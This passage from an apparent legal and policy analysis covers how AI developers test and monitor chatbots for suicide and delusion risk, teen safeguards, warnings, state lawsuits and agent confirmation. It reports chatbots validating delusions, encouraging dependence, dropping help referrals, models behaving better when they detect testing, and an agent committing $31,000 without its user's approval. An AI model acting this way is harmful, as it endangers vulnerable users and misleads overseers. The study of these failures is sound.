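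The direction of the change is more trustworthy than its size. In a separate analysis, Moore and colleagues estimated that each additional 100 messages made GPT-5.4 about four percentage points less likely to discourage harm. They controlled for how often earlier replies in the conversation had discouraged it, so conversation length seems to matter in itself. OpenAI has acknowledged the same weakness, so a developer that tests only short conversations is ignoring a known problem.

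It would struggle to justify that on grounds of cost. Running and scoring the standard version of DelusionEval cost between $34 and $228 per model in fees, and 28 runs of GPT-5.4, most of them to study longer histories, cost about $1,850. Collecting the logs was harder because it required the users' consent, and eight researchers reviewed the selected stretches by hand, partly to remove personal details. Even so, under Judge Hand's formula this is a trivial burden for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

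### Users who turn down help

Lawyers for Alice Carrier's mother say that when Alice did not want to call a crisis line, GPT-4o agreed with her. A test that ended when the chatbot first recommended help could not have detected that kind of failure.

Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, tested this situation in September 2026. They ran 2,550 scripted conversations, 150 with each of 17 chatbots. The simulated user began by disclosing suicidal thoughts, ranging from a passive wish to be dead to an intention to act that day. Whenever the chatbot recommended outside help, the user declined, for example by writing "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you." Once the chatbot stopped recommending help or the user had refused ten times, the user changed the subject to medieval history.

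All 17 chatbots recommended outside help in every conversation, nearly always in the first reply. A test that checked only for this would have made them look equally safe, and they would probably have satisfied the crisis referral requirement in California's SB 243. But Claude Opus 5.5 kept recommending help through an average of 0.01 refusals, while Gemini 3.7 Flash did so through an average of 9.94. Eight of the chatbots stopped recommending help after the user's first refusal in at least half of their conversations.

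Persistence alone is a poor measure of care, as the following results for five of the chatbots show.

| Chatbot | Conversations in which it still recommended help after ten refusals | Replies after a refusal that asked about the user's safety | Conversations in which it recommended help again after the change of subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3% | 2.0% | 99.3% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 26.0% | 97.0% | 82.7% |
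| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 100% | 76.0% |
| ChatGPT's default model | 0% | 98.4% | 34.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 83.5% | 1.3% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating its recommendation but rarely asked whether the user was in danger. Claude Opus 5.5 always asked, and usually brought up outside help again later. Some users might well find Claude's approach more helpful than repeated referrals to a crisis line.

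Other chatbot behavior is harder to defend. The chatbots that gave up sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support, which could deepen a lonely person's dependence on them. Only 2.0% of the 8,818 replies that urged outside help after a refusal asked why the user did not want it, although programs that train laypeople in suicide prevention teach them to work through obstacles to getting help. Someone who is afraid of the police turning up, or who waited an hour on hold last time, needs a different suggestion from someone who is embarrassed.

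A reasonable developer would continue its test conversations after the user first refuses outside help. It would score whether the model keeps asking about danger, tries to learn what is stopping the user from seeking help, and later returns to the subject of outside help. It would not give credit for merely repeating the same suggestion.

### The product as users meet it

Nepal and colleagues accessed the models through the developer API, without system instructions. An app's users get a model plus the company's instructions, filters and perhaps a character for it to play.

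*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested finished products through their public interfaces. The researchers, from Singapore's media and technology regulator and the AI safety organization FAR.AI, invented six users, including teenagers and an elderly widow. A language model played each user at two stages, first with suicidal thoughts but no plan, then with an explicit plan. Another model counted harmful behaviors, such as validating hopeless beliefs or describing methods of suicide, in 960 conversations of 20 turns each.

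The companion apps, Replika and three characters on Character.AI, averaged 15.1 instances of harmful behavior per conversation, compared with 5.0 for four general-purpose chatbots. But Grok 4.3 accounted for more than half of the general-purpose total. It averaged 12.0 instances, while GPT-5.5 averaged 2.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 1.4. Grok usually identified that the user was in crisis and behaved harmfully anyway.

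The averages depended heavily on the user's stage. Once the user had a plan, Replika's average rose from 6.0 to 18.0 and Grok's from 8.9 to 15.1, while GPT-5.5's fell from 3.0 to 1.3. A developer that tested only vague expressions of despair would not have known whether its own product's average would rise or fall when the user had a plan.

Liao and colleagues could not tell whether the failures came from the models, their instructions or the design of the apps. The developer of a general-purpose model can find out by running the same conversations with different instructions. If its customers build companion apps, it can write a few dozen sets of instructions like theirs, including one that tells the model to act as a devoted girlfriend, and test the model with each.

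A developer should also test the model without any system instructions. Anthropic runs its evaluations of replies about suicide and self-harm this way to get a clearer view of the model's underlying tendencies. In June 2026, it reported that Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model, had become worse in some respects at discussing these topics. It dealt with this largely by changing the system instructions on claude.ai, its own website. That may have been a quick and sensible way to protect the website's users, but other companies' apps don't automatically get those instructions. To protect the users of those apps, Anthropic would need to pass the instructions on or fix the model itself.

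Filters need testing too. One of the models in DistressBench came with a filter that left 7.5% of conversations without a reply. It blocked about a third of the conversations in which the user was becoming more agitated, but fewer than 1% of those in which the user was planning suicide. A test that counted only harmful replies would have scored every missing reply as a success.

### Every new version

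Nepal and colleagues tested two consecutive versions of five of the chatbots in their study, and the newer version gave up sooner in all five cases. The changes were small for Claude and Gemini, but the average for both OpenAI models fell by about half. After a refusal, GPT-6 Sol advised users to put the means of suicide out of reach in 64.7% of its replies, down from 94.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI's own results for GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model in the same family, suggest the opposite. Besides its gains in conversations where danger emerges gradually, Astra outperformed its predecessor in all six categories OpenAI tested with protections for users under 18 switched on, including self-harm and emotional reliance. Both sets of results could easily be right, because Astra and Sol are different models and the tests measure different things. OpenAI's main score is the share of replies that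 its policies allow, and a reply that stops mentioning outside help may still be allowed.

In *GPT 5.5*, the commentator Mowshowitz similarly objected that OpenAI's mental health tests for an earlier model don't show whether a reply helps or harms the user. The DistressBench results partly support this criticism, since most models tested avoided harmful statements but left out much of what the clinicians wanted.

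Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model's mental health results were comparable to those of Claude Opus 5. That fits with Nepal's finding that both models gave up almost immediately. Comparing a model only with its predecessor is of limited use because the predecessor may have had the same weakness. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes researchers' criticism that Anthropic had reported the June decline too quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. The researchers noted similar declines reported in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5.

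Even two models released together can perform differently on the same test. In OpenAI's mental health test, GPT-5.1 Instant scored 88.3% and GPT-5.1 Thinking, which reasons longer before answering, scored 68.4%. A developer that tested one and assumed the other would score the same would have been off by about 20 percentage points.

Small differences between versions are hard to detect. Suppose the old version fails in 10 of 1,000 conversations and the new one in 20 of another 1,000. The failure rate seems to have doubled, but the 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from slightly below zero to about two percentage points, so chance could explain it. The developer can reduce this uncertainty by testing both versions on the same conversations and using more of them. It shouldn't treat an inconclusive comparison as proof that the new version is safe.

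### What a clean result proves

Suppose a model gets through 1,000 test conversations without a single failure. If its true failure rate is *p* and the conversations are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in *n* of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, statisticians usually set this probability to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

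Under a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, a developer that finds no failures in 1,000 test conversations can be 95% confident only that its model fails in no more than about 0.3% of such conversations. If each of the roughly 1.2 million possibly suicidal people who use ChatGPT each week had one such conversation, a 0.3% failure rate would mean about 3,600 failures.

To reduce that upper limit to 12 failures, the developer would need 300,000 conversations without a failure. The computing might be affordable, since Moore and colleagues paid at most about four cents to generate and score each reply in the standard test, and 300,000 similar replies would cost less than $12,000. Finding that many different conversations would be harder.

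Repeating the same opening messages doesn't help nearly as much as adding new ones. Nepal and colleagues used 15 opening messages and ran each one ten times with every chatbot. If a chatbot had passed all 150 conversations, the rule of three would put the upper limit on its failure rate at 2%. But if it nearly always responds to the same opening in the same way, the test has in effect only 15 independent cases, and the upper limit is about 18%.

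An automated judge that misses failures weakens the result further. If it misses one failure in five, a clean result in 1,000 conversations is compatible with a failure rate of about 0.37%, or 4,500 cases among the 1.2 million users. A judge that is too strict, wrongly failing 1% of good replies, will report about ten failures in 1,000 conversations even for a perfect model, and someone has to read those replies to find out whether the failures are real.

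The calculation also assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones. OpenAI has described its own as closer to a "worst case", typically very long and containing bad replies from earlier models. Passing tests like these would be more reassuring than passing easy ones, but failures in them do not directly predict failures among ordinary users. OpenAI made the general point in a note it added to the Astra system card about its tests of whether the model stays within its instructions: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

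A developer can take reasonable care and still release a model after 1,000 test conversations without a failure, because reasonable care does not require certainty and no test could provide it. But the developer should recognize that the model may still encourage self-harm in some conversations, and should not tell users that it never does.

### Whether the tests measure the right thing

A scripted user follows the script however the chatbot replies. Nepal's simulated user had no age or history and refused help in the same words every time, whereas real people explain themselves, hesitate and sometimes change their minds. DelusionEval has a similar problem because its user messages come from a log. Even if the tested model's reply would have calmed the real user, the next message is just as agitated as before. Liao's simulated users could respond to what the chatbot wrote, but a language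 model playing a suicidal widow may not behave much like one. Because these methods have different weaknesses, a developer learns more by using several than by greatly expanding one.

Automated judges have biases. In DistressBench, longer replies tended to score higher, and the top-ranked model wrote the longest replies. When Rein and colleagues adjusted for length, that model fell to seventh place. Longer replies may deserve somewhat higher scores, since it takes words to name a crisis line, but a person in distress might not read 747 words, the model's median reply length. Liao and colleagues had six experts review the definitions in their rubric but not the judge's scoring, so the exact counts in their study are less reliable than the large differences between products. Developers also make ordinary mistakes. Nearly three weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI corrected its scores on a health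 test that it had run with the wrong settings.

A model may also detect signs that it is being tested and behave better than usual. OpenAI lists this as a limitation of its alignment tests of Astra, and checks whether the model's written reasoning mentions how it will be graded. Moore and colleagues warn that their data could contain clues that a conversation is a test. To protect users' privacy, they replaced real names with invented full names, some with professional titles, which look odd in an intimate conversation. Developers can reduce the problem by making test conversations as realistic as possible, but they can't rule it out.

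Role-play makes scoring even harder. Moore and colleagues read the written reasoning of Qwen3.5, an Alibaba model, and found that it often justified harmful replies by treating the conversation as fiction. One user wanted to travel the world telling people about the chatbot's "inception". In its reasoning, Qwen wrote that it should not claim to be sentient "in a scientific sense", but it then replied in character as a loving being who had been born for this mission. That reply would have been fine if the user had been a novelist. A developer needs test conversations with users who are pretending and users who are sincere, to check whether the model detects when a user has stopped pretending.

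The hardest problem is that experts disagree about what a good reply is. Nepal and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established how a chatbot should respond when a user refuses help. Part of the DistressBench score depends on disclaimers, such as a statement that the chatbot can't replace a professional. The median model met only 8.3% of those criteria, but this score may make the models look worse than they are, because the software that drafted the rubrics put a disclaimer criterion in every one, and the clinicians often disagreed about whether a reply had met it.

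Rein and colleagues showed 22 models pairs of replies, one of which met a criterion that the model had missed. Usually the model had not judged that reply to be better, though it could tell which reply met the criterion once it was told what the criterion was. When the missing item was a referral or another practical step toward help, models argued in 39.4% of their explanations that leaving it out was right. A developer could probably train its model to include these steps, but it would first have to decide whether the clinicians or the model had better judgment about that user.

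A jury should therefore be cautious about treating a low overall score as proof of negligence. It can reasonably be much stricter about failures that do not depend on disputed clinical style, such as describing a method to someone who has a plan, or recognizing a crisis and offering no help. A developer with limited time should test for these failures first.

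## Product safeguards, warnings and safety claims

When tests show that a model handles some conversations badly, the developer can often protect users of its own app before retraining the model. It can add software that looks for signs of danger, restrict some features, or tell users and parents about the risk. OpenAI did several of these things on August 18, 2026, when it launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of instructions, filters and settings that OpenAI applies to ChatGPT accounts it believes belong to users aged 13 to 17.

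The launch also produced some of the best public evidence on how well such safeguards work. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes more than 4,000 test prompts, about half of them from before the launch, and rates the product an "unacceptable risk" for anyone under 18. The institute is part of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media and gets some of its funding from companies whose products it evaluates, according to its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026). OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of testing, so the new settings may not have caused every difference in the results. The institute also did not measure how often its scorers agreed with one another.

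### Detecting danger and referring users to help

Most safeguards depend on a classifier that estimates from the conversation whether the user is at risk. A positive result can trigger a helpline message, an alert to another person or a switch to a different model. Anthropic added such a classifier to claude.ai in late 2025, with a banner that points users to sources of help.

Explicit statements are the easiest to detect. Common Sense Media (2025) and a Stanford mental health laboratory tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. The chatbots had improved at responding to explicit talk of suicide but consistently failed to recognize other mental health conditions that affect young people.

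Before the 2026 tests, three psychiatrists decided that 201 of 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a doctor. ChatGPT provided such a resource 77% of the time before the launch and 74% afterwards. The share of replies that named a hotline fell from 33% to 23%, with large differences between topics.

| Topic of the prompt | Replies naming a hotline, before launch | Replies naming a hotline, after launch |
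|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 88% | 77% |
| Psychosis | 64% | 32% |
| Depression | 63% | 3% |
| Mania | 25% | 0% |
| Substance use | 4% | 58% |
| Eating disorders | 0% | 0% |

A doctor may be more useful than a hotline to a depressed teenager who is not suicidal. ChatGPT became less likely to refer users to a specific kind of professional (58%, down from 68%), though more likely to suggest talking to a trusted adult (94%, up from 87%). It also gave a crisis resource for 27 of 30 prompts about attention deficit disorder, though none called for one. Users who see too many referrals may stop reading them.

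A bigger concern is that ChatGPT asked far fewer questions after the launch. Before it, virtually all its replies to the 201 prompts contained at least one question, often to check whether the user was in danger. Afterwards, 13% did. In one prompt, a teenager's friend had sent a picture of a cut, said goodbye and stopped answering. The Youth AI Safety Institute suggests that "Where is she?" would have been a better response. Nepal and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT's default model the same month without teen settings, found that it asked about safety in nearly every reply after a user refused help. The teen settings may therefore have suppressed the questions, although the two sets of conversations were also quite different.

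Since September 2025, OpenAI has also switched some sensitive conversations to a slower, more careful model, which lets it use that model only where needed. But the switch can't help if the classifier misses the danger, and the new model still has to continue the old conversation, including any bad replies. In the DelusionEval study, GPT-5.4 discouraged self-harm less often when given a longer conversation history, so a switch after 300 messages probably protects the user less than one after three. OpenAI's published scores mostly describe its models rather than the switching system, so outsiders can't easily judge whether the switch happens in time.

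### Ending a conversation or suggesting a break

Michael Lines argues that OpenAI should have made GPT-4o stop conversations about self-harm. In August 2025, Anthropic let some Claude models end conversations, but it intended this for persistently abusive users and told the models not to do it when someone might be in imminent danger. That exception is sensible for the same reason that locking a suicidal user's account is risky. Ending a conversation may also achieve little, because the user can usually open a new one in seconds. Character.AI took a broader step in November 2025 by ending open-ended chats for users under 18.

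Testers saw break reminders, a much milder measure, twice in nearly 2,000 prompts after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, each time in a conversation of more than 150 messages. They saw none during three-hour sessions in which they sent almost 400 prompts across several chats. ChatGPT apparently measures the length of each chat rather than the time a teenager spends in the app, so a teenager who starts a new chat for every subject may never get a reminder.

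OpenAI could count time across the whole account at very little cost, so it would struggle to argue that this is too great a burden, especially since SB 243 requires a reminder every three hours for users it knows are minors. A plaintiff suing over a missing reminder would still have serious difficulty proving causation, because the tests did not measure whether reminders make anyone stop.

The app also interrupted dangerous conversations with requests for feedback that served OpenAI's interests. After a tester described four days without sleep and hearing voices, ChatGPT prompted the tester to choose the better of two replies. An hour into a conversation about disordered eating, it prompted the tester to rate the app in the App Store. Turning off these requests in sensitive conversations would be an easy precaution. It would also keep the preferences of people in psychosis out of the data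 OpenAI uses to improve its models.

### Memory and human-like behavior

A chatbot's memory can carry a user's delusion from one conversation into the next, so a developer might keep such beliefs out of memory or turn memory off for users at risk. But deleting what a user has disclosed can also be dangerous. One tester, posing as a 13-year-old, described three days without sleep, hearing voices and receiving secret messages, then wrote "forget everything i said. I was joking lol". ChatGPT replied that it had removed the disclosures from memory, though it also recommended talking to an adult. A safer design would stop using the details to personalize replies but keep a brief record of the danger for the app's safety systems.

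Developers can also limit how human a chatbot seems. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) states that ChatGPT should not use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. The Youth AI Safety Institute sent ChatGPT 168 prompts about relationships and growing up from accounts registered to a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old, before and after the launch, and found that most replies had hardly changed.

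ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual role-play. But it answered "Are you cheating on me?" in the role of a partner, and it told a user whose friends were worried about how much the user talked to it, "You don't have to stop talking to me." That last reply is a fairly clear failure, because it weakens the influence of people trying to help. The institute also objects to phrases such as "I understand" and "I'm glad you told me". This seems too strict, because a chatbot that avoided them might sound so cold that a distressed teenager stopped confiding in anyone.

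### Estimating a user's age

Teen protections work only if the app can identify teenagers. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (January 2026) announced that ChatGPT would estimate whether a user is a teenager rather than rely only on the birth date they give. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the software uses signals such as the topics a user discusses, the times of day they use the app and the age of the account. Adults it misidentifies as teenagers can send a live selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company that deletes these within seven days.

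ChatGPT's age-detection system at one point mistook about 12% of minors for adults, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarized in Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. At that rate, it would misclassify about 12 million of the roughly 100 million teenagers who use ChatGPT each week. OpenAI replied that its system met industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that adults have complained of being mistaken for minors.

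Mistaking a teenager for an adult is more harmful than mistaking an adult for a teenager. An adult in the teen version loses access to some content and has to prove their age to get it back, which is a real loss of privacy. A 13-year-old in the adult version loses every protection designed for teenagers. A reasonable developer would therefore accept misclassifying many adults, though not an unlimited number, to avoid missing one child.

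In the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, testers used accounts registered to 19-year-olds to send about 1,000 prompts over seven days about subjects such as middle school and puberty. ChatGPT never moved the accounts to the teen version, even after testers wrote that they were 13 and its replies acknowledged this. A week may be too short for software that relies on patterns of use, but interpreting "I am 13" doesn't require a pattern. The failure to switch the accounts could also matter under SB 243, because some of the law's duties apply only if the operator *knows* that a user is a minor, and OpenAI might have difficulty denying that it knew a user's age after its chatbot had repeated it.

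### Alerts to parents and trusted contacts

Since September 2025, parents have been able to link their ChatGPT account to their teenager's. The parent can then block use at certain hours and receive an alert if OpenAI detects a serious risk, but cannot read the conversations. The teenager has to agree to the link and can remove it at any time. Testers got around the blocked hours by changing the device's time zone. Before testing the new version, the Youth AI Safety Institute warned in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that parental controls do not help most families, because people do not understand or adopt them.

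To test the alerts, the Youth AI Safety Institute created more than a dozen new teen accounts, linked each to a parent, and held explicit conversations about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour. No parent received an alert. In separate tests that lasted weeks, parents received four alerts. The two from before the launch arrived three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure, and the two from after the launch arrived within an hour.

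The institute concluded that alerts depend on a long history of worrying messages rather than on how serious any one message is. OpenAI said instead that alerts don't work until accounts have been linked for about three hours. It added this requirement to its help pages only after the institute had shared its findings. The requirement does not explain every missing alert, because some of the test accounts had been linked for longer, though the institute does not say how many. The test is therefore better evidence that parents can't rely on the alerts than of why the alerts fail.

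Sending an alert can also be wrong. One of the test's invented users, a 14-year-old named Amara, lived with an abusive father and wrote that he would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him. The test counted the missing alert as a failure, but alerting her father might have put her in more danger. A careful developer would allow for such cases, perhaps by offering to alert a different adult.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature, launched in May, that lets an adult user name another adult to be notified about a serious risk of self-harm. That person has a week to accept. If the software detects such a risk, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, usually aiming to finish within an hour, and decide whether to send the contact a short notice without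 any of the user's messages.

OpenAI gives no figures on how many people have signed up or how often the feature misses someone. Isolated people may have nobody to name, and a user can remove the contact at any time. The feature covers only self-harm, so it would probably have done little for Stein-Erik Soelberg, who believed that people he knew were trying to kill him.

### When a warning is not enough

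Under American law, warning users about a danger generally does not excuse a developer from improving a safeguard if a reasonable redesign would have removed the danger. Under the *Restatement*'s volume on products, a manufacturer should adopt the safer design first and use warnings for the risks that remain, because people overlook warnings, forget them or decide to take the chance.

In *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998), a mechanic tried to fit a 16-inch tire to a slightly larger wheel, despite a prominent label warning him not to, and the tire exploded. The Texas Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the manufacturer because a safer design was available and its competitors already used it. By the same reasoning, OpenAI could not excuse a model that encouraged delusions just by disclosing that it did so.

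For the remaining risks, the content of the warning matters. In *Pavlides v. Galveston Yacht Basin* (1984), a federal appeals court required a warning to catch the user's attention, explain the specific risk clearly and be as forceful as the danger justified. ChatGPT's notice that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information does not meet this standard for emotional dependence. A lonely teenager could come to talk only to a chatbot even if all its facts were right, and checking them would not reduce that risk.

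OpenAI could reply that people already know they can become too attached to things they enjoy, and that the law does not require warnings about obvious dangers. This may be a fair answer for mild overuse. But OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken during a long conversation, and few users would guess that.

A better warning might read: "Some people come to depend on ChatGPT and withdraw from friends and family. In long conversations, it may agree with false beliefs, and its safety features may work less well. If you are losing sleep or feel that only ChatGPT understands you, take a break and talk to someone you trust." The app could show this when a user signs up and again when their use becomes heavy. The warning should not claim that ChatGPT causes loneliness, because the trial by OpenAI and MIT could not establish that. Parents would need a separate notice explaining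 when alerts may not arrive.

Even a good warning may not influence a user who is already deluded, and a plaintiff has to show that a better warning would probably have prevented the injury. A parent may find this easier to show, because they could testify that they would have checked their child's phone if they had known the alerts were unreliable.

Advertising can also undermine a warning. In *Stevens v. Parke, Davis & Co.* (1973), a woman died after taking an antibiotic that could destroy bone marrow. The manufacturer had warned doctors of the danger, but the California Supreme Court held that a jury could find its heavy promotion of the drug had led doctors to disregard the warning. A developer has a similar problem if it puts a cautious notice under the chat box but tells parents elsewhere that the product is safe.

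### The states' suits over safety claims

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on June 1 against OpenAI and Sam Altman, focuses on such claims. It quotes OpenAI's statements that safety is "core to our mission" and that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default", and alleges that the company knew the product was dangerous. Its examples are deaths described in private lawsuits, and studies in which researchers posing as teenagers got harmful advice.

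The eight states that sued on October 14 make similar allegations. They have the same lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in their complaints. The states argue that OpenAI misled parents, partly by giving its app age ratings of 12+ and 13+, and that some of its safeguards are easy to get around. They want penalties, damages and court orders to change ChatGPT. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of the states also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless their alignment with human values can be demonstrated.

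OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" that many competitors lack, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It acknowledged that no system can be perfect, promised more safeguards, and pointed to its parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate model protections. It also called for state policies that cover the whole industry. A week earlier, the institute had published its results on all three protections. The results do not show that OpenAI's competitors do better, but the states' lawyers will use them.

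Deception is a different wrong from negligence, which requires a plaintiff to prove that carelessness caused an injury. Under Florida's consumer protection law, as the Florida Attorney General summarizes it, a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it would probably mislead a reasonable consumer and leave them worse off. The state can seek up to $10,000 for each willful violation, which is one where the company should have known its conduct was deceptive. A developer can therefore deceive people by exaggerating its safeguards even if they are excellent, and it may be negligent even if it openly admits they are poor.

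The same facts can still prove both deception and negligence. Suppose a developer's own tests showed that its parental alerts missed most first mentions of suicide. The results would help prove deception if the developer kept telling parents they would be alerted, and would also help prove negligence if it could have fixed the alerts cheaply but did not. Florida bases its deception, negligence, design-defect and failure-to-warn claims on the same 171 paragraphs of allegations. It also accuses OpenAI of *unfair* practices. That claim resembles Judge Hand's weighing because it depends on whether a practice's benefits outweigh the substantial injury it causes and whether consumers could reasonably have avoided that injury.

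Some of the statements are much easier to challenge in court than others. "Core to our mission" is so vague that a court may treat it as ordinary corporate talk, and OpenAI can point out that "helps keep teens safe" is not a guarantee. The company was more specific in its August announcement, where it told parents that users who state an age between 13 and 17 are "automatically placed into ChatGPT for Teens". If OpenAI meant only the age given at registration, many parents would not have understood that.

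Florida's complaint also has weaknesses. It alleges that the free version of ChatGPT had no "gatekeeping or age verification mechanism whatsoever", although OpenAI had announced age prediction more than four months earlier. Its design-defect claim is weak because the main alternative design it proposes is a chatbot without the harmful features, and another it lists, more safety testing, is not a design.

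### Agents that act for the user

An agent that can send messages or spend money can do harm before the user has read anything. Iowa's suit includes a separate claim about how OpenAI tested autonomous agents. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) describes a case that *The New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He could not pay this, but eventually spent nearly 4,000 euros to attend.

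Yao proposes a "Reasonable Agent Standard" for developers, based on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people plan and act together. It has four architectural commitments:

- **Constraint verification gates:** Before an action that is irreversible, affects other people or has serious financial or legal consequences, the agent describes what it plans to do and waits for the user to confirm.
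- **Epistemic transparency:** When users may rely on the agent's advice for an important decision, it shows its sources and how uncertain it is.
- **Runtime grounding:** During long tasks and in sensitive areas, the system checks periodically that the agent is still pursuing the user's stated goals.
- **Forensic logging:** The developer or deployer keeps tamper-evident records of instructions, actions and approvals.

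Confirmation is the most convincing of these. A spending limit or a request for approval would have put Heyneman's sponsorship on hold until he woke up, with almost no inconvenience to him. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex already ask for permission before some technical steps, such as running commands. Yao would extend this to steps with legal consequences, such as signing a contract or publishing an accusation. A user who knowingly gave up some of these checks would share more of the blame, but a general permission to "send replies autonomously" would not cover defaming someone.

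Yao offers no measurements of how well confirmations work. If an agent asks about every trivial step, users may start approving requests without reading them, just as they may ignore needless crisis referrals. A developer would have to test which actions should require confirmation. Showing uncertainty is even harder because language models often misjudge how likely they are to be right. Negligence law might not have helped Heyneman in any case, since his loss was purely financial.

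The standard also works less well for conversations like Soelberg's. Yao applies it to a companion chatbot that drifts into encouraging self-harm, and argues that the system should have checked whether the user wanted the conversation to go that way. But a delusional user might well say yes, and for that user the developer needs a safeguard that does not depend on approval.

Yao considers the standard easy to audit because a court can check whether a product has the required features without judging the model's answers. That check is useful, but it doesn't show whether the features work. ChatGPT for Teens had break reminders that did very little. Jurors would also need to know how often an agent's confirmation requests appeared before harmful steps, and how often users understood what they were approving.

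## Monitoring real use and acting on what it shows

Until people start using a product, its developer can only guess how many of them will ignore a warning or approve a harmful step without reading it. The developer therefore has to keep learning after release and act on what it learns. Under section 10 of the *Restatement*'s volume on products, a seller can be liable for staying silent about a danger even if it discovers the danger only after the sale. A reasonable seller would give a warning if:

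- it knows or should know that the product poses a substantial risk;
- it can identify the people at risk, who probably do not know about it;
- it can reach them with a warning they can act on; and
- the risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

The *Restatement*'s commentary adds that constant monitoring is usually too burdensome to require, though a seller with reason to suspect a serious new danger may have to investigate. That limit makes sense for a ladder, whose maker doesn't know who is using it. But ChatGPT's conversations pass through OpenAI's servers, and OpenAI can show a warning to any user, so it would struggle to argue that monitoring or warning is impractical.

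A developer that hosts its own model can also fix it. Makers of ordinary goods seldom have to recall them unless a regulator orders it. California's standard jury instructions, however, let jurors find a manufacturer negligent for not recalling or retrofitting a dangerous product. Recalls are slow because the maker has to find the owners, whereas OpenAI took about a day to withdraw its April 2025 update of GPT-4o. A developer that has published a model's weights can announce a danger and release a corrected version, but it can't make anyone switch.

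### How monitoring works

Software first scores messages or whole conversations for signs of danger. Because it will miss some dangerous ones, the developer also needs to review a random sample of the conversations it did not flag. Trained reviewers read the most serious cases and decide whether the danger is real. They can then restrict or close the account, alert a contact the user has chosen, or in rare cases refer the user to the police. Closing an account stops only one user, so engineers also need to hear about the model's failure. They can add the conversation to the release tests and retrain the model, which changes its replies to everyone.

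A company can be fairly good at every step and still mishandle many dangerous conversations. If its software catches 90% of them, reviewers recognize 90% of those, and the company responds properly to 90% of what the reviewers recognize, it handles only about 73% well.

### What 20,000 real conversations showed

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) measured how well one such system worked. It studied Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, which employs four of the paper's six authors. The chatbot itself can recommend a helpline, and a separate classifier monitors what users write and can display a banner with crisis resources.

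The researchers randomly chose 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to share their data for research. A language model checked each conversation four times for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-injury. Psychologists then read the conversations that the model had flagged but the app's classifier had missed.

| | September | December |
|---|---|---|
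| Flags needed, out of four checks | 1 | 3 |
| Conversations flagged | 576 | 224 |
| Already caught by the app's classifier | 300 | 156 |
| Read by psychologists | 276 | 68 |
| Confirmed as involving suicide or self-injury | 45 | 35 |
| Confirmed, but the user got no crisis resources | 3 | 0 |

The chatbot recommended help in 77 of the 80 confirmed cases that the classifier missed, which is good evidence for having two independent layers. One user had invented a code of shapes and colors for self-harm and how close they were to it. When the user later relied on the code alone, the classifier missed it but the chatbot recognized it. A developer writing test prompts would be unlikely to think of such a code. The researchers also ran four published tests, two of which were so easy that nearly every model got a near-perfect score.

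Stamatis and colleagues report a failure rate of 0.38%, or three of the 800 flagged conversations. But the psychologists judged that 264 of those 800 did not involve suicide or self-injury. Excluding those 264, the rate is 0.56%, assuming the classifier's detections were right.

To look for cases that both the classifier and the language model had missed, clinicians read another 600 random conversations. Six involved suicide or self-injury, and the chatbot had offered crisis resources in all six. The researchers calculate with 95% confidence that the system fails in at most 0.5% of all conversations. But only 1% of the conversations involved any such risk, so a 0.5% failure rate would mean missing half of them. To show that the system misses no more than 1% of users at risk, clinicians would need to find about 300 such users with no failures, which would mean reading about 30,000 random conversations.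 Testing ChatGPT would require an even larger sample, because a smaller share of its conversations involve suicide.

The study also measured only whether crisis resources appeared. One of the three users who got none wrote afterwards that talking to Ash had taken away the urge to self-harm, which suggests a helpful conversation can be counted as a failure.

In December, the researchers raised the number of flags needed for review because the psychologists could not keep up. They had evidence that this was safe. None of the 318 September conversations with only one or two flags involved an at-risk user who got no crisis resources. A developer with overloaded reviewers should likewise check past conversations for cases it would miss before it raises a threshold.

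### *Raine v. OpenAI*

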